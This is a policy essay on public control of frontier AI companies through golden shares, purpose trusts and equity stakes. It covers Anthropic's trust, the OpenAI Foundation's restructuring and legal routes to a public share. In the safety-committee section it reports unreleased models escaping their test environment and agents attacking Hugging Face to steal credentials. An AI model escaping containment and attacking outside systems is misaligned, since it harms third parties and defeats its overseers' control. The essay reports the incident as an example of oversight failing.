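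Those figures do not show that founder control makes companies perform better. Founders of the most promising companies can demand more votes because investors are eager to buy the shares, so the better results may come from the companies rather than the share classes. Shareholder returns are also a poor measure of a structure meant to let directors sacrifice some of those returns. The figures do suggest that investors will buy shares with hardly any power, at least when they trust the people who hold that power.

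Critics disagree about whether the trust has too little power or too much. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Since then, the trust's publicly known actions have mostly been appointments. These matter, but they are not evidence of what the trustees would do in a serious conflict with the founders.

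The secrecy that the same critics complained about has become less of a problem. For three years the public had to rely on Anthropic's summary of the trust agreement, despite calls for the company to publish the whole agreement. Stock market rules designed to protect investors also gave the public a chance to learn who could overrule the trustees.

The opposite objection is that nobody can easily remove guardians who do a bad job. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who called Ben & Jerry's independent board "an ill-considered arrangement" because its members could do whatever they wanted, however much they damaged Unilever. The LTBT's trustees choose their own successors, and they could in principle harm the company through bad appointments without losing money themselves.

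Anthropic's override partly addresses this objection but strengthens the first, because a way to remove incompetent trustees can usually also be used to remove trustees who are right but inconvenient. One solution would be to let the override replace individual trustees but not reduce the trust's powers, and to have someone independent of the company choose the replacements. The founders could then remove an incompetent trustee but would have no reason to expect a more compliant replacement.

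Anthropic's own business plan could test the trust. According to Mowshowitz, the company tells investors that it intends to use its AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also finds that Anthropic is unwilling to slow down unless the whole industry does. If the trustees decided the plan was too dangerous, they would oppose the founders, the employees, the business partners and nearly every investor at once. Nothing in their record shows whether they would do this, although an AI company most needs an independent trust for decisions of this kind.

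Wise objects that four people can control the vote of such an important company, and that public shareholders have to take the founders' suitability on faith. The trust does limit those four, because they cannot choose most of the board. But only four trustees were serving in October, and three would have been a majority, so seven people across the two groups could have decided almost everything that shareholders and trustees decide at Anthropic.

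### How close this comes to public control

Anthropic has shown that the legal parts of the proposal can work in one of the world's most valuable AI companies, but it has combined them differently than Seger and colleagues suggested.

| Part of the proposal | What Anthropic has |
|---|---|
| A share that can outvote all the others | Class F, which belongs to the founders |
| A purpose trust that holds the share | The LTBT, which holds a different share that elects most directors |
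| A committee chosen by lot or election | None; the trustees choose their successors after consulting the company |
| Someone who can take the trustees to court | Under the terms described in 2023, the company and large, long-standing groups of stockholders |

The purpose of the trust is to benefit humanity, but the people with a right to enforce it were the company's owners. They had good reason to sue trustees for wasting the company's money, but much less reason to sue them for ignoring a danger to the public while profits were rising.

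Changing who chooses the trustees would do more for public control than changing the Class T share, which already has the power to select a board. The trustees elect their own successors, so they could invite a randomly chosen jury to interview candidates for the empty seat and then vote for the jury's choice. This wouldn't require amending the charter, though they would still have to consult the company. Later trustees could abandon the practice, so it would be weaker than a right written into the trust agreement, but it would show whether a jury could do the job.

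Gaining control of the general vote is harder, because a public trust could receive a share like Class F only if the founders gave theirs up or enough of them left.

That will eventually happen, since the Class F share depends on at least three of seven specific people, while the LTBT has no end date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. Public investors would then control the general vote, and the trustees would still choose most of the board, without the founders there to oppose them. If the trustees are still choosing their own successors by then, a few people the public never selected will have more power over the company than they do today.

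## What control does the OpenAI Foundation have?

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, holds the deciding votes in OpenAI, so two state attorneys general can supervise how its directors use those votes. Anthropic's trust has no comparable public supervisor. But the Foundation's directors choose their own successors, and most also sit on the board of the company it controls.

### Two kinds of shares

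OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

The Foundation's Class N common stock gives it the sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and a veto over certain company decisions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which quotes parts of the company's charter, lists decisions that need the Foundation's written approval, including changing the company's mission, selling material assets, issuing more Class N shares, and creating most other kinds of shares that vote in board elections. The company also needs this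 approval to weaken the Class N rights through a merger.

The Foundation also owns ordinary equity. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it held 26 per cent of the company in October 2025, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 per cent. By September 2026 the Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and AI policy advocates.

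The Foundation can remove directors at any time. Shareholders can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote, under a charter clause that Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) cites. Shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board this way in any twelve months. If each share has one vote and the October 2025 holdings still apply, they would need about 90 per cent of the votes outside the Foundation, and they could not succeed without Microsoft. The Foundation would then choose the replacements. The clause is therefore a poor way to take over the board, but it might make individual directors more reluctant to displease investors.

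The ordinary equity gives the Foundation a financial interest that Anthropic's trustees do not have. If delaying a model for safety reasons cut OpenAI's value by 5 per cent, the Foundation would lose about $10 billion on paper. By comparison, in March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. It also has a warrant, a right to extra shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant will make the Foundation favour speed. The temptation is weaker than an investor's, since the money would go to charity, but directors with large charitable plans might still feel it.

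### November 2023

The nonprofit had more power on paper in 2023, when its board directly controlled the management of the for-profit business. *Non-profit motives*, an article from the week after the crisis, names the six directors: OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and outsiders Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Under the bylaws, a majority of the board could add or remove directors.

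On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board, which they could do without anyone else's consent. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave few details. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the decision and found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

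By Monday, Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had offered jobs to Altman and Brockman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it too, so only three directors still supported the dismissal. Some investors looked into suing.

The employees' letter had no legal force, so the directors could have refused its demands. But they would then have controlled a company with almost nobody to build or run its models. Microsoft would have had the staff as well as its existing licence to OpenAI's technology, which covered everything short of AGI. If the directors were worried about safety, refusing might have moved the same work to a company they could not supervise.

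Many employees also had money at stake. OpenAI had been seeking a valuation of up to $90 billion in a sale of existing shares, according to a press report cited by Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024), and buyers would have been very unlikely to pay that for a collapsing company. The directors might have persuaded some employees to stay by explaining what Altman had done, but they did not give a detailed account during the crisis.

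Late on 21 November, the board agreed to bring Altman back. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers joined. Four directors had been enough to dismiss the chief executive, and the staff had reversed their decision in under five days. The nonprofit kept all its legal powers throughout, and the old directors used them to appoint their replacements.

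### The bargain of 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to take most of those powers away from the nonprofit. A new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would pay for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder.

Opponents appealed to the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit was incorporated, and California, where it operated. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from April 2025, argued that OpenAI's charitable purpose was to make sure AGI benefited humanity, whether or not OpenAI built it. The letter concluded that giving up control would breach the directors' duty to the public. A petition published by the San Francisco Foundation argued that California could intervene because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets there.

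On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Ten days later, OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" and that the nonprofit controlled the company and would continue to. The claim about continued control was true of the revised plan, but not of the earlier plan that had provoked much of the opposition. In a second letter, Not For Private Gain objected that the new company's directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless its charter gave them one.

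Like the Reuters trustees in 2007, the attorneys general had leverage because a large deal was waiting for their answer. OpenAI wanted their assurance that they would not try to stop the restructuring. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* reports that Microsoft could also block it, and agreed in exchange for new partnership terms and a stake worth $135 billion. Delaware News (2025), the state government's news service, lists the Delaware attorney general's main concerns as the priority of the safety mission, the nonprofit's control and fair treatment of the nonprofit in the deal.

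By 28 October the two offices had obtained 20 commitments. The most important ones for control are in the table.

| Commitment | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|
| The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | The Foundation, under the charter; both attorneys general |
| In safety and security decisions, the company's directors consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests | The Foundation, by replacing directors or suing as a large shareholder; both attorneys general |
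| The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has an approval right over the company's safety and security decisions, and can stop a release even if the model meets the company's own risk limits | The Foundation, under a contract with the company; both attorneys general |
| The Foundation gives 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new company mission or weaker Class N rights | Both attorneys general |
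| The company reports publicly on its mission at least once a year | Both attorneys general |
| Within a year, a second Foundation director stays off the company's board | Both attorneys general |
| Both headquarters stay in California, subject to the directors' duties | California's attorney general |

The attorneys general can sue if OpenAI breaks these agreements. Disputes over California's agreement go to a state court in San Francisco. The attorneys general can also use charity law against Foundation directors who neglect their duties, for example by keeping a company director who undermines the mission. Kathleen Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, has said, "we are not shy to go into the courtroom".

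California gets 21 days of notice but no veto. An attorney general who opposed a merger could hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but would probably need a court order to stop it. The Foundation's board may also give up its Class N shares. The memorandum ends if both sides agree in writing, so a future attorney general friendlier to OpenAI could release it from every promise to California. Ordinary Californians are not parties to the agreement and would have no obvious way to object.

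### What the nonprofit kept and what it lost

Not For Private Gain called the result a "substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan, but still "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's charitable mission. OpenAI described it as a success, and its board chair wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit remained in control and now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives" (Taylor, 2025).

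They agree on most of the facts but disagree about how much the lost protections matter. Before the restructuring, the mission came ahead of profit in everything the business did. It now has clear priority only in safety and security decisions. For instance, OpenAI's directors could consider a strict AI law's cost to shareholders when deciding whether to lobby against it. Not For Private Gain criticizes the safety and security rule for not explicitly covering lobbying. The nonprofit also lost its right to govern any AGI that OpenAI builds, though it kept its powers over safety and the choice of directors.

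The financial exchange is harder to judge. In 2023 the nonprofit reportedly owned about 2 per cent of the business, but investors' profits were capped and the nonprofit would have received everything above the cap. It gave up that right in exchange for the 26 per cent stake and the warrant. This is a good bargain if OpenAI becomes an ordinary successful company, but it could be a very bad one if AI companies come to own much of the world economy, because, as Obsolete points out, the caps might have brought the nonprofit trillions of dollars. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about the warrant or the old caps for outsiders to work out whether a good or a bad bargain is likelier.

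### Two boards with mostly the same members

In June 2026 the Foundation had eight directors, and seven of them also sat on the company's board. The eighth was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July. In September Paul Christiano, one of the original trustees of Anthropic's trust, joined only the Foundation's board. Unless someone has left since, the Foundation has eleven directors, nine of whom make up the company's entire board.

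Replacing the company's board against its wishes would take six of those eleven votes. If Kolter and Christiano wanted to do it, they would need to persuade four of the other nine directors, whose own seats or colleagues would be at risk. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman, who is one of them.

OpenAI says that the shared membership avoids "fragmented governance". That is a reasonable aim, and directors who know the business well should supervise it better. But the Foundation's right to replace the company's directors matters most when the two disagree, and they are unlikely to disagree while the same nine people sit on both boards.

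The nine directors' duties also depend on which board is meeting. On the Foundation's board they must serve the mission and the public, while on the company's board they may consider shareholders' profits, except on safety and security. The attorneys general required annual training on the difference, which would help a director who was confused about it but would not correct bias. Not For Private Gain notes that Vélez and Vince both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The company's own board decides whether a director with such connections counts as independent.

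Christiano's appointment seems to meet the requirement for a second director who serves only the Foundation. The memorandum refers to a "current" director, though, so a strict reading might require someone already on both boards to have left the company's board. Still, the appointment added expertise. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on testing advanced AI models for the US government. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

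### The safety committee's record

The Safety and Security Committee is the Foundation's most direct form of control. Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had formally asked for two model releases to be delayed. Its requests for more information had delayed other releases, and Kolter said that nobody at the company had resisted. The public doesn't know which models these were or how much the delays cost. Even so, his testimony is better evidence of a working check than anything yet public about Anthropic's trust.

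A security failure that summer showed how much could go wrong before a release. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of unreleased models when they escaped their isolated environment. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". The models crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed testing three days later. About 700 AI agents then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over a weekend and stole some of its internal credentials. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible.

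Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. It lists the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions as "potentially noncompliant", a cautious label, since staff may have been careless rather than greedy. The committee consists of part-time directors, and as of September 2026 the campaigners had found no evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the company. When a lawyer in the Musk case asked Taylor about safety researchers at the Foundation, Taylor called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

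The limits of the committee's power are also unclear. Its rights are in a contract and a 2024 board resolution, and OpenAI has published neither. The memorandum mentions oversight of "model development and deployment", but the only drastic step it specifies is halting a release.

That gap could soon matter. When Christiano joined the committee, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). In November, Christiano said of the labs' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Such research happens long before any release. Christiano would have to convince the rest of the committee to stop it, and outsiders cannot tell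 whether the contract would then let the committee do so.

### What an attorney general adds

The main advantage of having an attorney general enforce the charity's purpose is that the company cannot choose, dismiss or stop paying them. A private purpose trust may have to rely on an enforcer the company picked.

The restructuring shows why public enforcement matters. OpenAI's leaders proposed that the nonprofit give up control. An enforcer of a private trust might have agreed, or lacked the money to fight the proposal. Two public officials, under pressure from campaigners, obtained terms that the nonprofit's leaders had not included in their original plan.

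Each attorney general answers to the voters of one state. California's memorandum praises OpenAI for bringing the state thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars a year, and commits the company to keeping its headquarters there. British ministers wanted similar promises for Glasgow when BP took over Britoil. A Californian official has little reason to ask what people in Lagos or Jakarta think of the risks, although OpenAI's mission covers those people too. An article published in Lawfare during the negotiations argued that leaving such an important decision to two attorneys general was a flaw in AI governance.

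The officials also have a narrower question to answer than a public committee would. They can ask whether the Foundation's directors were loyal and careful. Directors who considered the evidence honestly and accepted a 2 per cent risk of disaster might have broken no duty, even if most people would have refused that risk.

The public has no direct way to express that refusal. Nobody outside the Foundation's board elects its members or selects them by lottery, and OpenAI's leaders meet the attorneys general in private. Orson Aguilar, a leader of a coalition that opposed the original plan, asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether the Foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". None of the 20 commitments reserves a few board seats for people chosen by the public, which would have been one way to address this.

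## How could the public obtain such a share in an existing AI company?

Anthropic and OpenAI have already issued shares powerful enough to give the public control, but the public does not choose who votes them. A trust could obtain one of those shares, or a new one, only if the company consented or a law made its consent unnecessary.

| Route | Source of legal power | Who must agree | Main obstacle |
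|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary charter amendment | Delaware company law | The board, the shareholders and any class of shares that the change would harm | People with control seldom give it away |
| Term of an investment | Company law and contract | The company and the investor | Other investors offer money without the condition |
| Settlement or regulatory approval | The law that the regulator enforces | The company and the regulator | The company has to need something from the regulator |
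| Condition of public money or contracts | The law that provides the money | The company and the agency | Strong companies can refuse the money |
| Statute | Congress or a state legislature | Nobody at the company | Winning the vote, and possibly paying compensation |

### Asking the company

At Anthropic, an amendment would need the votes of the founders and of the board, most of whose members the trust can choose. At OpenAI, it would need the Foundation's approval. Stock exchange rules would probably limit a listed company to a narrow veto share.

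Directors would also have to justify giving control away. In *Paramount v. QVC* (1994), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors who sell control must seek the best value for shareholders, who will not get another chance to be paid for it. In a company without a controlling shareholder, investors could argue that giving control to a trust without payment breaches this duty. They would have a weaker case at Anthropic or OpenAI, where ordinary investors never had control to sell and directors are allowed to weigh other interests because the companies are public benefit corporations.

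Changing who directs the existing shares would be easier than transferring them. The OpenAI Foundation's directors and Anthropic's trustees could each fill a few seats with people picked by a citizens' jury. A start-up could go further and put a golden share in its first charter, while the founders still hold all the votes, so that every later investor would know the terms before paying. A company already worth hundreds of billions of dollars would probably need a stronger reason to adopt one, such as the threat of a hostile law that persuaded Yandex.

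### Making it a term of investment

Anthropic created its trust's share during a funding round, and another investor could ask for something similar. Suppose an AI company is raising $20 billion, and a group of public pension funds offers $5 billion of it if a citizens' trust receives a veto over certain model releases. The company will compare this with offers that don't require a veto, so the funds could compete by paying 4 per cent more per share than other investors, in effect spending about $200 million on the veto. But pension trustees have a duty to retired workers and would have to explain how the veto helps those workers. A charitable foundation would have more freedom to make such an offer, though foundations usually have less money.

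The federal government can also invest. *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* (Harrell, 2025) identifies one agency with clear standing authority to buy shares, the Development Finance Corporation, which Congress set up in 2018 to promote economic development abroad. The agency can take only minority stakes.

### When the company needs permission

The U.S. government obtained its golden share in U.S. Steel through a review of a foreign takeover. Under the Defense Production Act, the reviewing committee may impose "any agreement or condition" that reduces a risk to national security. Harrell thinks these words are broad enough to cover a golden share, partly because the company can always abandon the deal instead. The words do not appear to require the government to hold the share itself, so a condition could name a trust as the holder.

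The condition would still have to address national security. A committee that could stop the release of a model capable of designing weapons might qualify, while one concerned with chatbots' effects on children probably would not. This route is also unavailable if the company never does a deal that needs foreign investment clearance.

A company might also offer a veto share to settle a lawsuit, much as OpenAI made promises to the attorneys general to save its restructuring. A regulator has the most leverage just before it approves a deal or drops a case, so it would need the share in place by then.

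Congress might try to create this leverage by requiring a licence to release powerful models and making a golden share a condition of the licence. A company would probably cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a Supreme Court case about a federal programme that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop, 47 per cent in one year, to keep prices stable. The government argued that growers had accepted this by choosing to sell raisins. The Court ruled that the government could not make people give up property without payment as a condition of permission to carry on an ordinary trade.

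The government could cite *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the Supreme Court let a regulator demand and disclose safety data as a condition of selling pesticides. The result might depend partly on whether judges saw an AI model as a hazardous product, like those pesticides, or an ordinary one, like the raisins in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). Even if they saw it as hazardous, a permanent vote over the whole company is a much larger demand than safety data.

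### When the company wants public money

In August 2025 the US government acquired 9.9 per cent of Intel, the chipmaker. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) reports that much of the $8.9 billion price came from grants the government had promised Intel but not yet paid. The CHIPS Act, which funded the grants, neither authorised nor prohibited taking shares in return. Harrell thinks the deal probably complied with the letter of the law but not its spirit, because the government also released Intel from some of its commitments to build factories.

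Intel was in trouble and could not easily refuse to give the government equity. The Biden administration had not asked chipmakers for equity, partly because most would have turned down the grants and kept manufacturing in Asia. Leading AI companies could also turn down government money as long as private investors were eager to fund them. The government would have more leverage if it offered something that investors cannot supply, such as federal land for a data centre.

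Another obstacle is the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, which lets an agency establish or acquire a corporation "to act as an agency" only if a law specifically authorises it. Harrell reports that government lawyers in the 1990s thought this might stop agencies from acquiring stakes in companies, especially controlling ones, though the one court to consider the question seemed more lenient. The government's stake in Intel is easy to defend because it is a minority stake, but a golden share with a majority of votes would be much harder to defend. If an independent trust held the share, the agency could argue that it had acquired nothing, but a judge might not accept this if the agency had set up the trust and chosen the committee.

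Harrell suggests that the legal question may not reach a judge for some time, because a company that has agreed to a government stake is unlikely to challenge it. A competitor, a shareholder or a company that lost a grant after refusing to give up a stake might sue, but each would face procedural hurdles. This makes legally doubtful deals easier to complete, but the public could then rely for years on a share that a court might later cancel.

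### Taking the share by law

A president who wanted to force a golden share on an unwilling AI company would need Congress to authorize it. In 1952, President Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to seize the mills without authority from Congress.

Congress would then have to comply with the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". Courts measure compensation by what the owner loses, not what the government gains, so the government might have to pay even for a share with no economic value. If the prospect of public control reduced a company's market value from $1 trillion to $900 billion, its owners could claim $100 billion.

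The government could reply that it had only changed the rules for running companies and had taken nothing. When a law reduces the value of property without transferring it, judges usually consider the size of the loss, what the owners could reasonably have expected, and the character of the government's action. Owners often lose these cases. But a law ordering a company to issue a controlling share to a named trust would look more like a transfer than an ordinary regulation would, and it is hard to predict which approach a court would choose.

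Because a tax is generally not a taking, Congress could demand shares as a tax, although opponents could argue that this is still a seizure of property. They could also argue that it is a "direct" tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. Such a division would be unworkable for an industry concentrated in a few states. A golden share would be especially awkward as a tax because it would raise no revenue. Congress might do better to impose a heavy cash tax and exempt any company that gave a golden share to an independent trust, though judges could decide that this tax was really a penalty.

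Delaware could also require large AI companies to issue a veto share to a public trust. Section 394 of its General Corporation Law lets the legislature amend the law at will and makes every amendment part of each company's charter. Shareholders could still claim compensation, but they bought their shares knowing that the rules could change. The bigger problem is that companies could move to another state, and Delaware depends heavily on the fees they pay.

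### The proposals of 2026

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. It would apply to businesses with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, data centres, computing equipment or advanced robotics. Each would pay a one-time tax in new shares that gave the Treasury half of the company. As the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains, a company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100. If it later issued shares to anyone else, it would have to give the government an equal number to keep the government's stake at 50 per cent. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate their AI operations from the rest.

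A seven-member commission would vote the shares and put as many people on each board as those votes allowed. The president would appoint the members from lists drawn up by the leaders of the Senate majority and the House, subject to Senate confirmation. No more than four could belong to one party. Members would serve five-year terms, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission would have to publish its votes at least quarterly.

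The bill would also free the commission's directors from the duty to shareholders that Delaware law would impose on a committee's directors. Nobody could sue the commission's directors for putting worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment or the company's solvency ahead of shareholders' returns.

The tax applies in proportion to every class of shares, including the special shares at two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Read literally, the bill would make Anthropic issue a second Class T share to the government, and the trust and the commission would have to agree on most of the company's directors or deadlock. The government would also receive half of OpenAI's Class N shares, which appoint that company's board. The bill might therefore give the government more influence over these companies than a 50 per cent stake suggests, or leave their boards with empty seats.

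According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a 5 per cent annual payment from the fund could give every American more than $1,000. That would cost about $350 billion a year, far more than the fund would receive in dividends, which Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, expect to total tens of billions of dollars a year at current valuations. The bill does not require the fund to sell shares to cover the difference, but to make the full payments, the fund might have to sell some of the shares that give it control.

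The bill has not become law. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), it was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, but the bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Sanders would have to reintroduce it, and it would then need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

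Altman's reported idea of a 5 per cent stake for US sovereign funds is much smaller. The public would receive a valuable asset but hardly any control, and none if the shares had no votes. Altman can offer only OpenAI's shares, so every other company would have to decide for itself. Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House as of early July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). In November Wu was still describing the 5 per cent stake as a proposal.

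Trump has expressed interest but has not settled on a plan. In early June he said that the government might take stakes in AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). He presented the idea as a way to enrich the American people (Hale, *'It would make 'em rich'*, 2026). By November his administration had acquired stakes in 40 companies, in industries including chips, minerals and nuclear energy, but it has not announced one in any of those three developers. It also has no formal fund to hold such shares. Trump ordered plans for a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that an executive order cannot create one (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*).

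The proposal most like a golden share came from Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan. Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026) calls for the public to elect or appoint a majority of the directors at every frontier AI company, or company that develops the most advanced models. This would give the public control but no money, though El-Sayed also supports the Sanders fund. His proposal is a campaign promise rather than a bill, and it doesn't specify whether officials or voters would choose the directors.

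### Three stakes in a trillion-dollar company

Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion and has 1 billion shares, each worth $1,000 and carrying one vote. It issues new shares to the public and receives nothing in return.

| | 5% voting stake | 50% voting stake | Golden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ordinary shares | 52.6 million | 1,000 million | None |
| Value of each ordinary share afterwards | $950 | $500 | $1,000, if investors expect no change in profits |
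| Value of the public's stake | $50 billion | $500 billion | Nothing |
| Public's dividends, if the company pays out $10 billion a year | $500 million | $5 billion | Nothing |
| Public's share of the votes | 5% | 50% | 50.1% |
| What the public can decide alone | Nothing | It can block any ordinary resolution, but cannot pass one if everyone else votes against it | Any ordinary resolution |

The 5 per cent stake would pay each American about $1.50 a year in dividends, and the 50 per cent stake about $15. Because small shareholders often don't vote, the public would usually win shareholder votes with the 50 per cent stake, as it would with the golden share. For control alone, the golden share is therefore only slightly better than the 50 per cent stake, which is worth $500 billion.

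The golden share could still be expensive for the other owners. If investors feared that the committee would delay profitable models and the company's value fell by 5 per cent, the owners would lose $50 billion, as much as they would by giving away the 5 per cent stake. The public would not receive that money, but it might get safer models, which could be worth far more or far less than $50 billion.

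The public could also have both a financial stake and voting control. The company could give the Treasury a non-voting 5 per cent stake, worth $50 billion, and give a trust the golden share. That share would give the committee 50.1 per cent of the votes but no profits.

### Would the company become part of the government?

The First Amendment stops the government from censoring people, but it does not usually apply to private companies, so an AI company can close a user's account because it dislikes the user's politics. If a golden share made the company legally part of the government, the company could lose that freedom.

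The leading case is *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), in which an artist sued Amtrak, the national passenger railway, for refusing to display his political advertisement on a billboard in New York's Penn Station. The Supreme Court held that Amtrak had to obey the First Amendment because Congress had created the company by a special law to pursue government objectives, and the government had kept permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

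The Sanders bill would probably not meet this test, because Congress did not create OpenAI or Anthropic and half of the votes do not guarantee a majority of directors. El-Sayed's plan would come closer if officials permanently appointed most of the directors. An independent trust would be least likely to meet the test if private trustees held the share and a lottery chose the committee, because no official would appoint anyone. This would be less certain if a statute set up the trust and a government department ran the lottery.

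Making the company part of the government might protect users from having their accounts closed over their opinions, but it might not protect the chatbot's answers from political influence. Judges could treat those answers as the government's own speech, and a government may generally choose what it says. A private company at least has free-speech rights. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that officials may not use threats to make private companies suppress speech they dislike. But the company would have to be willing to sue, which is less likely if an official can replace its board.

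### The debate over public shares

This danger to speech is the objection that applies to AI companies but not to steel or aircraft makers. R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* argues that people increasingly form their beliefs with the help of AI, so a government with a share in an AI company could shape public knowledge. An independent trust reduces the danger because it cannot threaten the company with prosecution or the loss of a contract. But the trust's committee might also want to change how a chatbot discusses abortion or immigration. A narrow purpose clause and an active enforcer would be the main protection, since the First Amendment would not restrain a private committee.

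R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Adam Thierer, argues more broadly that markets are a way of discovering which ideas work, and that officials with a stake would end up deciding which companies and technologies deserve support. Thierer prefers broad taxes and general regulations. Most of this objection does not apply to a trust with a share in one company, because it would have no subsidies to hand out. But the committee would still overrule commercial decisions, and its mistakes could lose the company customers or delay useful products.

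The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, worries about every major AI company having the same shareholder. The Sanders bill forbids the commission from coordinating competitors' conduct, but its directors would have the same goals at each company and might make the same choices without any agreement. Creating a separate trust for each company would mostly avoid this problem, which would remain if one trust held shares in several. Such a trust could face serious problems under competition law if it told all of them to delay their next models. The think tank also fears that other directors would give in to the government's representatives to avoid retaliation. They would have less to fear from a trust, although it could still dismiss them if it held a majority of the votes.

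Some supporters of public control oppose public shares. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier, who wrote a book together on AI and democracy, share the senator's aims but want to pursue revenue and control separately. They argue that a government with trillions of dollars in AI shares might weaken regulation or suppress competition to raise the shares' value. They suspect that AI billionaires are open to public shares because the billionaires expect to gain more from friendly policies than they give away in stock.

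They would raise the money through taxes, for example on data centres' energy use. To influence the technology, they would have public institutions build an AI model that private companies had to match or beat. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss model built with public computing resources. They acknowledge that it does not seriously compete with the best commercial models on performance, which is a large weakness in a plan that relies on competition. A public model could set an example on transparency or copyright, but it could not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

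Their objection to mixing revenue and control is much more persuasive, and it favours a golden share over an equity stake. A trust that receives no profits has no financial reason to want the company to grow. It would have such a reason if it kept its endowment in the company's stock, so the trust agreement should forbid that.

Wilkins and Tucker, of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, defend public equity mainly because it gives the public control. Voters cannot choose OpenAI's directors or decide whether a model should favour accuracy over keeping users engaged. Public shareholders could influence such decisions from inside the company, and faster than grants or lawsuits could. As an example, they cite the Granite City plant, crediting the government with its reopening, but its owner attributes the reopening to demand.

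Wilkins and Tucker note that Norway's sovereign wealth fund, though built on oil and gas, presses more than 7,000 companies to reach net-zero emissions by 2050. Sanders and Schneier reply that Norway's financial dependence on oil companies has held back its own climate policy. Both claims can be true, because a fund spread across thousands of companies can demand changes that might hurt a few of them, while a government finds it harder to restrain an industry that supplies much of its income. A fund that held only AI shares would be closer to the government's position.

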